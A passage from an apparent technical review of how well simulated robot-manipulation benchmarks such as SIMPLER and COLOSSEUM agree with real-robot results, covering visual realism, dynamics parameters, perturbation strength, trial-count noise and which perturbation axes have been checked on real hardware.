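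Making only part of the image more realistic may reduce a simulator's reliability. In SIMPLER's drawer tasks, MMRV was 0.087 with neither a real background nor matched textures. It worsened to 0.142 with the real background and matched drawer textures, then improved to 0.050 when the robot's appearance was matched as well. Li and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies between parts of the scene disrupt the policy. These figures come from only three policies, so a change in one ranking can alter them substantially.

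### Other reasons for disagreement

The simulated arm has to respond to commands as the real one does. When Li and colleagues replaced their tuned stiffness and damping with less accurate values, the MMRV for the Coke can task rose from 0.031 to 0.070 in one test and 0.100 in another. Contact is harder to reproduce. SIMPLER mostly covers rigid objects, and Morgan and colleagues simulate only rigid ones.

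Li and colleagues also varied the simulated can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction coefficient from 0.25 to 2.0. These changes altered success rates by up to 15%, but the MMRV for the can task stayed at 0.031. A developer can therefore compare these policies without knowing the can's exact mass. But the real can stayed the same throughout, so the test can't show whether a heavier can would lower a real robot's success rate by the same amount.

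Perturbations can also differ in strength between simulation and reality. COLOSSEUM's simulator draws from large sets of colours and textures, but its real tests use only two alternatives for each. Its simulated lighting test recolours three lamps at once, while the real test uses a spotlight. If the spotlight is a milder change, lighting will look less harmful in reality even if the simulator is perfectly accurate. Testers could reduce this problem by measuring the brightness and colour of the light that reaches the real table and matching them in simulation.

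Finally, small numbers of real trials limit how good the agreement can look. With 20 trials, a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. If the true rates across all conditions had a standard deviation of 25 points, a perfect simulator would reach an R² of only about

25² / (25² + 11²) ≈ 0.84.

Under these assumptions, chance would explain a modest part of the shortfall in Colosseum V2, where R² is 0.49, but most of it would need another explanation.

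### Which axes have real-robot evidence

The table lists the changes that testers compared by name between simulation and reality:

| Change | Compared by |
|---|---|
| Lighting, background and table surface | Pumacay and colleagues, Morgan and colleagues, Li and colleagues |
| Scene camera and distractors | Pumacay and colleagues, Li and colleagues |
| Colour and size of the handled object | Pumacay and colleagues, Morgan and colleagues |
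| Texture of the handled object, and colour, texture and size of the receiving object | Pumacay and colleagues |
| Missing instruction | Morgan and colleagues |
| Texture of the robot arm | Li and colleagues |

Nearly all of these concern appearance. None of the comparisons, including REALM's, covers friction, a new starting pose for the arm, a twisted wrist camera or a raised table. They also leave out the latent faults in LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR, such as rotated action frames, weak commands, delays and noise in the reported hand pose. Simulated results for these perturbations depend heavily on how the controller and contacts behave, so agreement between simulation and real robots on tablecloths and lamps gives little reason to trust them.

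Several latent faults would be easy to reproduce on a real robot. A program between the policy and the arm could rotate every command by 10°, halve it or delay it by a quarter of a second. The fault would have exactly the same strength as in simulation, which is very hard to achieve with lighting or clutter. Running the same policy with and without the fault in both settings would show whether its performance drops as much on the real robot as in simulation.
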